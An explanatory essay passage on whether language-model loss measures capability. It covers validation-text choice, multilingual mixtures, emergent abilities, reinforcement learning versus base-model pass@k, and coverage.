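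Engineers at Yandex, a Russian technology company, ran into this problem when choosing training settings for a new model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how they first followed the usual practice of choosing the settings that minimised loss on held-out training text. To test the result, they trained one model with the recommended batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters) and another with half that size. The second model did better on ten benchmarks and worse on one, with no significant difference on the other 48, although the recommendation implied that it should be no better.

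The engineers then compared the ranking of their models by loss with the ranking by average benchmark score, using several texts.

| Text for measuring the loss | Agreement with the benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected web pages | 87% |
| Benchmark material | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

The paper doesn't define the agreement score, but if it is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, 42% is below the 50% expected by chance. Averaging the predictions from several of the better texts raised the recommended learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, by about 60%, so the validation text directly affected how the model was built.

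The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because the engineers chose the code for its agreement with programming benchmarks. A text chosen this way may work well in practice, but it can't support the loss definition, because people who choose a text by how well the loss on it predicts benchmark scores are using the scores as their standard of capability and the loss as an easier way to estimate them.

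Defining capability by loss requires a reason for choosing the text on which loss is measured, and that reason can't refer to tasks. One option is a representative sample of everything people write. That still requires deciding how much of the sample should be program code and how much should be Finnish, and Huang's results suggest that loss on a text poorly predicts abilities the text doesn't cover. Another option is to report separate losses on many texts, but one model may have lower loss on code and another on poetry, in which case the definition doesn't rank them. The loss definition can always give a ranking only if someone has already decided how much weight each kind of text gets.

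### Ten languages

When a model is trained in several languages, the weight given to each language is explicit. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on different mixtures of ten languages. It compared the loss on held-out text in each language with accuracy on HellaSwag, on a test of pronouns and on a test of story endings, for ten combinations of test and language.

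Within each combination, models with lower loss had higher accuracy, whatever mixture they were trained on. A curve based on e^(−loss) accounted for 86% to over 99% of the variation in nine of the ten combinations, and 68% in the other, the Japanese pronoun test. Loss can therefore track ability across models trained on different text, at least when the models share a tokenizer and a type of architecture and the common text is in the language of the test. But each combination needed its own curve, so the same loss in French and Japanese doesn't correspond to the same accuracy.

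To compare whole models, the researchers had to combine the languages. They searched for the mixture with the lowest total loss, counting all ten languages equally, and arrived at 26% English, 20% Chinese and smaller shares of the other eight. A second search, for the best average HellaSwag score in five European languages, gave 95.7% English and 4% Croatian, with almost no French, German or Spanish.

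Cao and colleagues compared nine strategies for mixing languages in training text. The strategy that copied the mostly English proportions of a collection called FineWeb-2 had the highest total loss over ten languages, but the second-best HellaSwag average over five. These rankings don't clearly conflict, because they cover different languages and the HellaSwag averages were all between 32% and 36%. They do show that the best training text can depend on which languages and which measure are used.

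### Molecules written as text

The link between loss and ability is much weaker for some models trained on molecules written as lines of symbols, such as "CCO" for ethanol. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on up to 42 billion tokens of this notation. They tested the models on 36 tasks that required predicting molecular properties, including whether a compound acts against HIV and various quantities from quantum chemistry.

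The loss fell steadily with larger models, more data and longer training. Larger models also tended to do better on the tasks. More data helped up to 2.7 billion tokens, after which performance improved little or got worse. Longer training was the least useful for the tasks. Sagawa and Kojima followed one model through four passes over its data and tested it with a linear probe. On average, the results were best before the end of the first pass. On 26 of the 36 tasks, lower loss went with worse results. When they fine-tuned the whole model for each task instead, performance mostly levelled off early.

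The flatness of the minimum did not reliably predict the results either, although Liu and colleagues had proposed it to explain differences between models with equal loss.

Unlike the models in the other studies, these had at most 204 million parameters, filled in hidden symbols instead of predicting the next one, and needed further training before they could do any of the tasks. The results therefore don't overturn what Huang and colleagues found for large language models.

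These results show that a model's loss on text closely matched to a task can still be a poor guide to its performance on that task. The models' loss on the formulas of the test molecules also fell throughout training, so the problem was not that the molecules were unfamiliar. A formula doesn't state whether the molecule acts against HIV, and a model can get better at completing formulas without learning this. Web pages, by contrast, contain many questions followed by their answers, so a model must learn many of the answers needed for an exam to predict web pages well.

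## Why single abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly

As a language model grows or trains for longer, its loss usually falls smoothly. Its scores on particular tasks often stay at zero, or at the level of guessing, for a long time and then climb steeply. This is partly because the loss averages over every token, while a task score may depend on getting every one of a few particular tokens right.

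### What an average over tokens hides

Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a calculation, like the total at the bottom of an invoice. One model can't do the calculation and gives the right token a probability of 0.1. A later model can do it, and gives the token 0.9. If nothing else changes, the mean loss falls by

(ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.0022 nats

That is about a tenth of one percent of Chinchilla's loss, too little to see on a chart. A model could lower its loss just as much by raising the probability it assigns to the correct token from 0.50 to 0.511 on every tenth token, which might reflect only slightly better comma placement.

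### How steady gains become a jump

Averaging hides a sudden gain, but scoring can make a steady gain look sudden. For example, if a task has 20 steps that must all be correct, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^20.

| Success per step | Loss per step, if a step is one token (nats) | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.08% |
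| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 adds about one point to the score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70. On a test of 100 questions, the model at 0.70 would almost certainly score zero and appear to lack the ability. Real steps are not independent, and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, but this general pattern of slow and then rapid improvement is common.

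A score could therefore rise steeply because the skill appeared suddenly, or because the skill improved steadily but was measured with a strict scoring rule. Researchers have developed theories based on the first explanation and have used the second to criticise many reported jumps.

### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, treat the smooth loss curve as the sum of many sudden gains. They make three assumptions:

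1. Predicting text depends on a large set of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't.
2. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and larger models get further down the same list.
3. The k-th quantum on the list helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

For the simplest version, they also assume that each token depends on only one quantum and that missing a quantum always costs the same extra loss. The loss above the floor is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the quanta that the model has not learned. After n quanta, this is roughly

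loss − floor ∝ 1/n^α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the formula has the same form as the size term in the Chinchilla scaling law. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models. At that value, a model has to learn ten times as many quanta to remove 17% of its remaining excess loss. Each new quantum changes the average loss so little that the loss curve looks smooth.

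The researchers first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask asks whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contain an odd number of ones, and some subtasks appear far more often than others. The networks' loss on any one subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the common subtasks, while the average loss across subtasks followed a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had designed the data to meet their assumptions.

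The pattern is less clear in language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss fell in one drop, but on most it fell at several model sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. They also concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

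To look for quanta directly, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" grouped 10,000 tokens by which of the smallest model's parameters would be adjusted to predict each one better. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes should follow a power law with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, because the measurement is compatible with any loss exponent from about 0.04 to 0.44.

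Later work has found more evidence of sudden learning beneath smooth average losses. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) analyze tokens that depend on several skills. Their method splits each change in a token's loss by the directions in which the parameters moved. They tested it on a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answers by their ordinary loss curves separated only the digit positions. Grouping them by the split curves also revealed when the model learned to carry a digit.

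The order in which a network learns skills probably depends on more than their frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) argues that it also depends on how hard each skill is, given what the network can already do. For example, computing x^8 may be much easier to learn if the network first learns squaring and then applies it three times. In the paper's experiment, a network trained on 64 artificial tasks of equal difficulty did tend to learn the more frequent ones earlier, and the fall in the average loss lasted 22.6 times as long as the fall on a typical single task.

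According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model also usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with the number of training steps, although it predicts well how the loss falls with the number of parameters. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the quantization model to explain why the benefit of a larger language model depends on how much distinct text is available, since rereading the same text doesn't supply new rare skills.

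### Why combinations of skills may follow quickly

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) analyzes how a falling loss affects tasks that need several skills at once, starting from the excess loss, the part above the floor. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", any reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives the two groups equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats on who feared violence, and all of it is excess because a person would have no doubt. The floor makes up most of a model's total loss, so a change that is tiny compared with the total can be a large share of the excess, which reflects the model's misunderstandings.

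The theory assumes that each passage of text requires k skills, drawn at random from a very large set. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model understands the passage. The crucial assumption is that the model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text.

Under these assumptions, halving the excess loss brings pairs of skills up to the level that the theory previously guaranteed for single skills. Suppose we join the passages in pairs. Each double passage uses twice as many skills, and the model is about twice as likely to make a mistake on it. A model that makes half as many mistakes will therefore do as well on double passages as the old model did on single ones. By the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the excess loss takes roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Another tenfold increase in both brings groups of four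 skills up to the same level.

No training text could contain every combination of skills. Ten thousand skills can form over 400 trillion different groups of four, while Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model that can handle even a tenth of those groups must be combining skills that never appeared together in its training text.

Arora and Goyal support the theory with proofs rather than measurements of skills in real models, so its value depends on its assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is the one about multiple-choice questions. They prove that questions linked to the excess loss exist, but the questions in the proof ask which of two lists contains the next word, which is hardly a test of comprehension. The guarantees also don't identify which skills they cover. A typical one might state that at least 80% of skills fail on at most 16% of the passages that need them.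 Even if the theory is right, someone could infer from a model's loss that it has most skills at a certain level and still not know whether it can resolve pronouns.

### Whether the scoring creates the jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made sudden gains a major research topic. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters.

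One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one solved example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without any such change. GPT-3's failure did not indicate that a larger model of the same general kind would succeed.

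Wei and colleagues already suspected that the way tasks are scored partly explains the sudden jumps. On six tasks with such jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores had not improved. They thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right.

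*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) took the suspicion much further, arguing that most reported jumps come from scoring rules that turn a steady improvement per token into a steep curve, as in the 20-step example. Multiple-choice scoring does this too, because a model gets no credit until it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other.

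The researchers tested the argument on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, scores jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens had to change to make them correct, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

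The researchers next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring rules produced any jumps. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps in multiple-choice scores disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to the answers. The researchers also deliberately created a jump. They took networks whose reconstructions of photographs improved smoothly with size, counted a reconstruction as successful only if its error was below a threshold, and got a steep curve like the published ones.

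The arithmetic experiment is convincing because the answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. The LaMDA result is weaker because, as the Zhipu experiment showed, a model's Brier score can improve before it has learned any of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their claim to the cases reported so far and stress that they have not shown that language models can't have emergent abilities.

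*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a smoother score also leaves the original jump unexplained. People who want a working program care whether it works, not how many characters it would take to fix it. Hu and colleagues therefore kept the strict scoring but measured the success rate more finely. They had a model answer each question repeatedly, up to 100,000 times, until it had succeeded once or twice. This can detect a success rate of one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

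They expected success to follow a simple law in the number of parameters, N:

success rate ≈ e^(−c/N^α)

Here c and α are constants for the task. A fit to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters predicted that a model with 2.4 billion would solve 5.987% of the HumanEval programming tasks per attempt, and it solved 5.990%. The closeness of the match was partly luck, since three other predictions by the same method were off by 2% to 19% of the true value. Even so, the result shows that some apparent jumps are predictable if the measurement is fine enough.

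Other tasks did not follow the law. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which the model must learn an unusual pattern from a few examples, and on five of them growth in success sped up relative to the law as the models got larger. Multiplying the success rates of several steps can't explain this. If each step follows the law, the easy steps improve early and the hardest one then limits success on the whole task, so growth should slow down relative to the law. They suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, with the better one taking over only in larger models. They tested this loosely, by showing that a formula with two mechanisms fits the curves. The evidence is also limited to small models and 20 questions per task.

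*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a strict scoring rule but improves smoothly under a finer one. Under the task definition, the answer depends on what counts as success. If the task is to give the right sum, a model that gets four out of five digits right has failed, so a jump in its score reflects a real change in what it can do. The smooth measure is still useful because it may help predict the jump.

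### Gains and losses that cancel out

A flat score can also hide changes in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty and followed each group as models grew. Performance on hard questions first got worse and then better. On easy questions it first got better, then worse, and then steadily better. These invented scores, for a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, show what can happen:

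| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Second | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Largest | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that nothing happened until the largest model. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to predict when the overall score will rise sharply. They found the pattern in six multiple-choice tasks and caution that it may not hold for every task with a sudden jump.

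A model can get worse at a task while its loss improves. In *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026), Dahiya and Blondin gave Pythia models unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go shopping, and the sentence breaks off where it should say whom John gave a drink. The test was whether the models gave Mary, the right continuation, a higher probability than John. The model with 160 million parameters started near 50% accuracy, which is chance. After 2,000 training steps it was right only 31.7% of the time, and later it became almost perfect. Its loss on general text fell throughout this period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

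The researchers traced the dip to two mechanisms that develop at different times. Some attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another, copy the repeated name into the prediction. Another head, which develops later, suppresses that name. The share of its attention directed to the second "John" rose from less than 1% at the low point to 85% a thousand steps later. When the researchers transplanted only the fully trained version of this head into the model at its low point, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%.

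The dip also occurred in all nine other training runs examined, with an average low of 27.7%, so it was not an accident of one run. The average gap between the model's scores for the two names changed direction too, so the dip did not come from counting only right and wrong answers. The failure was still modest, because at the low point the model gave John a probability of 2.4% and Mary 1.2%, and would usually have written something else. The models were also small, and the test used an artificial kind of sentence. Similar reversals may explain some of the irregular curves in Gadre's experiments, where only 39% of tasks followed a predictable curve.

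### What a loss value leaves open

In an online debate in 2021, a forecaster pointed out that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text long used to compare language models. Branwen replied that the trend had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered. He argued that the loss figures don't explain why a model at 0.80 bits per character is useful when one at 0.90 is mostly useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. He imagined asking a forecaster at what loss a model could break into computers, or which ability would come next, and getting only an extrapolation of the loss. He also guessed that the smooth curve was the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs, similar to what Michaud and colleagues later proposed.

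The forecaster answered that researchers do study how loss relates to particular tasks. In Google's tests of a chatbot, for example, people's ratings of its replies improved almost linearly as perplexity fell. He also found it suspicious that the abilities said to jump were so hard to measure.

Later work partly supports both. Hu and colleagues predicted a programming score in advance, and the Zhipu experiment identified the loss, about 2.2, at which MMLU scores began to rise. But the programming forecast required small models that already succeeded occasionally, and the MMLU threshold became known only after models had crossed it, so researchers still can't use a loss value to predict an ability that no model has shown.

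Someone who defines capability by loss can accept all this. A thermometer ranks objects by temperature but doesn't show when lead melts, which people had to learn by heating lead. Similarly, loss could rank models by capability, while experiments establish which abilities go with which loss values. The comparison is imperfect because melted lead doesn't turn solid again as it gets hotter, whereas the Pythia model became worse at choosing between two names as its loss fell. A business that needs a model to add up invoices also learns very little from a loss of 1.92 until someone has tested similar models on invoices.

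## Ability gained after pretraining

Most of the evidence linking loss to ability comes from base models. The models people use have gone through post-training, and many write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Both practices raise task scores, but neither is designed to improve prediction of general text. Someone who defines capability by loss therefore has to say either that the higher scores don't reflect greater capability or that the base model already had the capability.

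Longer reasoning is the clearest case, because it doesn't change the model's parameters and so can't change its loss on any fixed text. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, selected problems on which models did worse than their reinforcement-trained successors when both were limited to about 4,000 tokens. The original models scored 44% on these problems under that limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens.

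Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one comparison in which it raised the score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, by nearly 30% when each model had one attempt. This training does not reward a model for predicting general text, and there is some reason to expect its loss on such text to rise. A good base model gives each continuation a probability close to how often writers would produce it, while reinforcement learning concentrates probability on answers that earn a reward. Any departure from the true probabilities adds to the expected loss. The effect on ordinary text depends on how far these changes spread beyond the trained tasks.

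### The claim that pretraining supplies the intelligence

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in 2023 that a model's intelligence comes almost entirely from pretraining. He compared intelligence to wealth, which people measure in the local currency, and proposed computation as the currency for language models of one general kind. If developers follow good practice, he argued, models trained with more computation are more intelligent. By his count, pretraining adjusts the parameters a trillion times or more and later training adjusts them fewer than a million times, so pretraining uses over 99.9% of the computation.

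Barak accepted that post-training makes a huge difference to usefulness, and that a small, well-tuned model can compete with one with ten times its parameters. But he distinguished usefulness from intelligence. He compared the base model to a forklift, which supplies all the strength but is useless without a driver.

The condition about good practice matters a great deal, since Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same computation to train and Chinchilla was clearly better. A stage of training can also take most of the computation without producing most of the ability. A pilot spends far more hours at school than in flying lessons, but school doesn't account for most of the ability to land a plane. Barak was also describing the models of 2023, and developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning.

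A more testable version of the claim is that post-training only makes a model do reliably what its base model could already do occasionally. If so, a base model given enough attempts should solve every problem that its post-trained version solves.

### Counting attempts

The usual measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

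pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A hypothetical model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. The number of attempts, k, can therefore change which of two models looks better.

| | Base model | Reinforcement-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt | 5% on every problem | 90% on four problems in five, 0% on the fifth |
| pass@1 | 5% | 72% |
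| pass@64 | 96% | 80% |

The base model can solve more of the problems, but a single attempt is nearly always wrong. In 64 attempts, it gives about three right answers and 61 wrong ones, which helps only if there is a way to tell which are right. Unit tests can do this for programs and proof checkers can for formal proofs, but few everyday questions come with such a check.

The measure becomes meaningless when k is extremely large, because even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

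### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. For mathematics, they started from five base models in the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without solved examples.

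With one attempt per problem, the reinforcement-trained models solved more problems than their base models. Somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. A base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. Tests on programming and on problems with pictures showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

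Lucky guesses could explain part of the mathematics result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K, and for five of the six they could judge on AIME24. The AIME24 sample is tiny, but the programming results are similar, and guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

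Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions. The solutions had perplexities as low as those of the base model's own more typical answers, which the researchers took as evidence that these lines of reasoning "already exist" in the base model. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems and because a low perplexity per token doesn't make a long solution likely. A given 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10^−79. Language models give some probability to every possible text, so in that sense every solution already exists in the base model.

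By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from a stronger one, meaning it was trained on reasoning the stronger model wrote, scored well above its base model at every k. So even by Yue and colleagues' account, some post-training adds abilities, and the base model's loss can't explain those that came from the stronger model.

### Why reinforcement learning might lose rare solutions

Common reinforcement learning methods have the model answer each problem several times and reinforce the answers that did better than the group's average. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts. With eight attempts per group, 92% of groups contain no correct answer, so every answer in them gets the same reward and those groups contribute nothing to training. Meanwhile, training on other problems can remove the rare solution. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026)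 finds that these losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. It proposes keeping the model close to its original probabilities on those problems. In a trial with 3,000 prompts, this preserved solutions that ordinary training lost.

Larger groups should help too, since the share of groups without a correct answer falls to 72% with 32 attempts. When Yue and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

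Problems that the model never solves give no training signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that require new ways of reasoning. The paper's answer is that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. So the limit that Yue and colleagues found may come from the usual training recipe rather than from reinforcement learning itself, as they acknowledge.

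### Whether later models solve anything new

Yang's study revisits the question by comparing 20 released models with the models they started from, and divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer before the tokens run out. Reliability is the gain from getting a larger share of finished answers right. Reach is the released model's gain on problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the starting model's advantage on problems that the released model finished eight times and always got wrong. For example, if a model goes from finishing 60% of its answers to finishing 90%, and 80% of finished answers are right both before and after, its score rises from 48% to 72%, and the whole gain comes from finishing.

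Under limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. With enough tokens, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up when the models tried again or someone read the solutions.

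A model that fails a problem eight times may still be able to solve it, so this test should overstate what reinforcement learning adds. That makes the small measured gain stronger evidence that the real gain is small. But the main physics set contained only problems that one of the models could already solve sometimes, which limits how much new ability the test could show (a second, unfiltered set gave similar results). All 20 starting models had also already learned to write long reasoning, so they had less left to gain than an ordinary base model.

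*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clear exception. Its 27-billion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning to write formal specifications, which state what a program must do in a form that a computer can check. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. With only eight attempts per problem, it solved 88.2%, which is more than the starting model solved with 256.

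Such specifications are probably much rarer in ordinary text than competition mathematics, so the model may have had more left to learn from reinforcement learning. *AuXSpec* cites earlier work in which long reinforcement training helped most where the starting model was weak. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities "remains debated", according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026).

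Part of the disagreement is about words. If training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a million to nine in ten, one person will say it brought out an existing ability and another will say it created a new one. For anyone who needs a proof and can make only ten attempts, the model has gained an ability.

If Yue and colleagues are right about everything except distillation, their result shows that a base model's success over hundreds of attempts limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Success over many attempts is a measure of task performance, so the result supports the loss definition only if a lower loss means better performance on that measure.

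### Coverage instead of average loss

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study that relation mathematically in *The Coverage Principle*. The simplest form of post-training they consider is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a checker returns the best one. This can work even if the model is unlikely to give a good answer on any one try, as long as the probability isn't much below 1/N.

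With p for the true distribution of responses in the training data and q for the model's, they define

Cov_N = the probability that p(y given x) / q(y given x) ≥ N

where x is a prompt and y is a whole response drawn from p. This is the share of real responses to which the model gives no more than 1/N of the probability they should have. Despite the name "coverage profile", a lower value is better. If a good answer has a true probability of 20% and the model gives it 1%, the ratio is 20. The answer counts as missed at N = 10 and as covered at N = 100. At 1% per attempt, the model will find it within 300 attempts 95% of the time.

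The excess loss on a response is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. An average can be large because of a few disasters, while coverage only counts how many responses fall beyond a limit. Take two invented models:

- Model A predicts 99% of responses perfectly and gives the remaining 1% a probability too low by a factor of e^1000. Its average excess loss is 10 nats per response, and Cov_100 is 1%.
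- Model B gives every response a probability too low by a factor of e^5, or about 148. Its excess loss is only 5 nats, but Cov_100 is 100%.

Model B has the lower loss. But if each prompt has one right answer, model B finds it within 100 attempts about half the time, while model A gets 99% of the prompts right on the first attempt. In a more extreme case, the training data for a simple model that learns by counting may not include a response that occurs once in 10,000 examples. The model then gives that response a probability of zero, so the model's expected loss is infinite, though it misses only 0.01% of responses.

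A low loss does guarantee good coverage if it is low enough. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ (excess loss per response) / (ln N − 1)

for N above e. The excess loss of a response adds up over its tokens, however, so the guarantee becomes useless for long texts. At Chinchilla's estimated 0.16 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has an excess of 160 nats. To be sure of missing no more than 10% of responses, N would need nearly 700 digits.

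Results in practice are much better than this, and the paper's main theorem gives a reason. Every training example that a model misses at level N adds at least ln N to its loss, compared with the true distribution. A model that misses many examples therefore can't have the lowest training loss. Under the theorem's assumptions, learning to predict the next token also improves coverage, which can become good while the excess loss is still large. The guarantee doesn't depend directly on the response's length.

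### An experiment in which the loss falls and coverage gets worse

Chen and colleagues tested this on small transformers that had to find a path through a network of numbered points. In each network, four paths led to the target, but the training examples showed only one, chosen by a rule. In 90% of the networks, the rule favoured odd or even points depending on the layer, and in the other 10% it favoured the opposite. Telling the two kinds of network apart required a calculation too hard for the models to learn in the time they had.

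The model had earlier trained on both kinds in equal shares. During training on the uneven mixture, the loss kept falling, while coverage first improved and then got worse. A simplified calculation shows why by treating the choice of rule as a single guess and comparing a model that gives each rule half its probability with one that has learned the 90–10 split.

| | Even split | 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|
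| Loss on the choice of rule (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The second model has a lower loss and does better with one attempt, but it does worse with eight because it often doesn't try the rare rule in any of them. Reinforcement learning produced the same reversal in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but here ordinary prediction training alone causes it.

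Across the saved checkpoints, loss and coverage predicted success with few attempts about equally well, and coverage was the better predictor with many. In a second experiment, excess loss grew in proportion to path length, while coverage ended up about the same.

Nobody can compute coverage exactly on real text, because p is unknown there. Chen and colleagues instead propose a tournament between checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they measure the share of held-out responses to which each rival gives at least N times as much probability, and take the largest share as the checkpoint's score. The checkpoint with the lowest score wins. In the path experiment, the tournament picked checkpoints with better pass@N than choosing by loss did.

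The experiments used tiny models and an artificial task, designed to make the two measures diverge. The theory assumes that the training data contain good answers to the task. Its proofs cover best-of-N sampling, but Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed remain unclear.

The result partly supports the use of text prediction to measure capability, since coverage depends on the same probabilities as the loss. A defender of the loss definition could replace the average loss with a measure like Cov_N. But they would have to choose N, and the sensible choice depends on how many attempts the task allows, so the new definition would include part of the task definition.

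### A better predictor that learns less from fine-tuning

A base model's loss can also be a misleading guide to how much the model will gain from later training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters using different strengths of weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and is usually set to 0.1. They then fine-tuned the models on worked solutions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects, and tested them on new questions.

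The clearest reversal came from OLMo-2-1B, a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the amount usually considered the best use of computation.

| Weight decay | Loss after pretraining | Accuracy on five language tests before fine-tuning | Reasoning tests after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% | Lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% | Highest |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% | Better than at 0.1 |

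Before fine-tuning, the ranking by loss was correct, at least on those five tests, but after fine-tuning the model ranked first by loss performed worst. The model at 1.0 had about 10% higher perplexity than the model at 0.1 but learned the reasoning tasks better. In three of the other four groups of models, the strength that gave the lowest loss was also lower than the one that gave the best results after fine-tuning. In the fourth, the largest model, the same strength was best on both measures, but Han and colleagues tried only three strengths on it.

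Because the models in each group differed only in weight decay, it must have caused the difference, which persisted across changes to the learning rate and other settings. Why it did so is less certain. With stronger weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily identify the topic or mood of a text from the model's internal activity, and the model overfitted its training text less. Either effect might help the model learn new tasks. Liu and colleagues had already found models with almost equal loss that differed after further training, but in this case the model with the higher loss performed better after further training.

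Models with lower loss still tended to get better results overall. Han and colleagues also warn that in very large models trained for much longer, the advantage of a lower loss may outweigh the advantage in learning. They tested only fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

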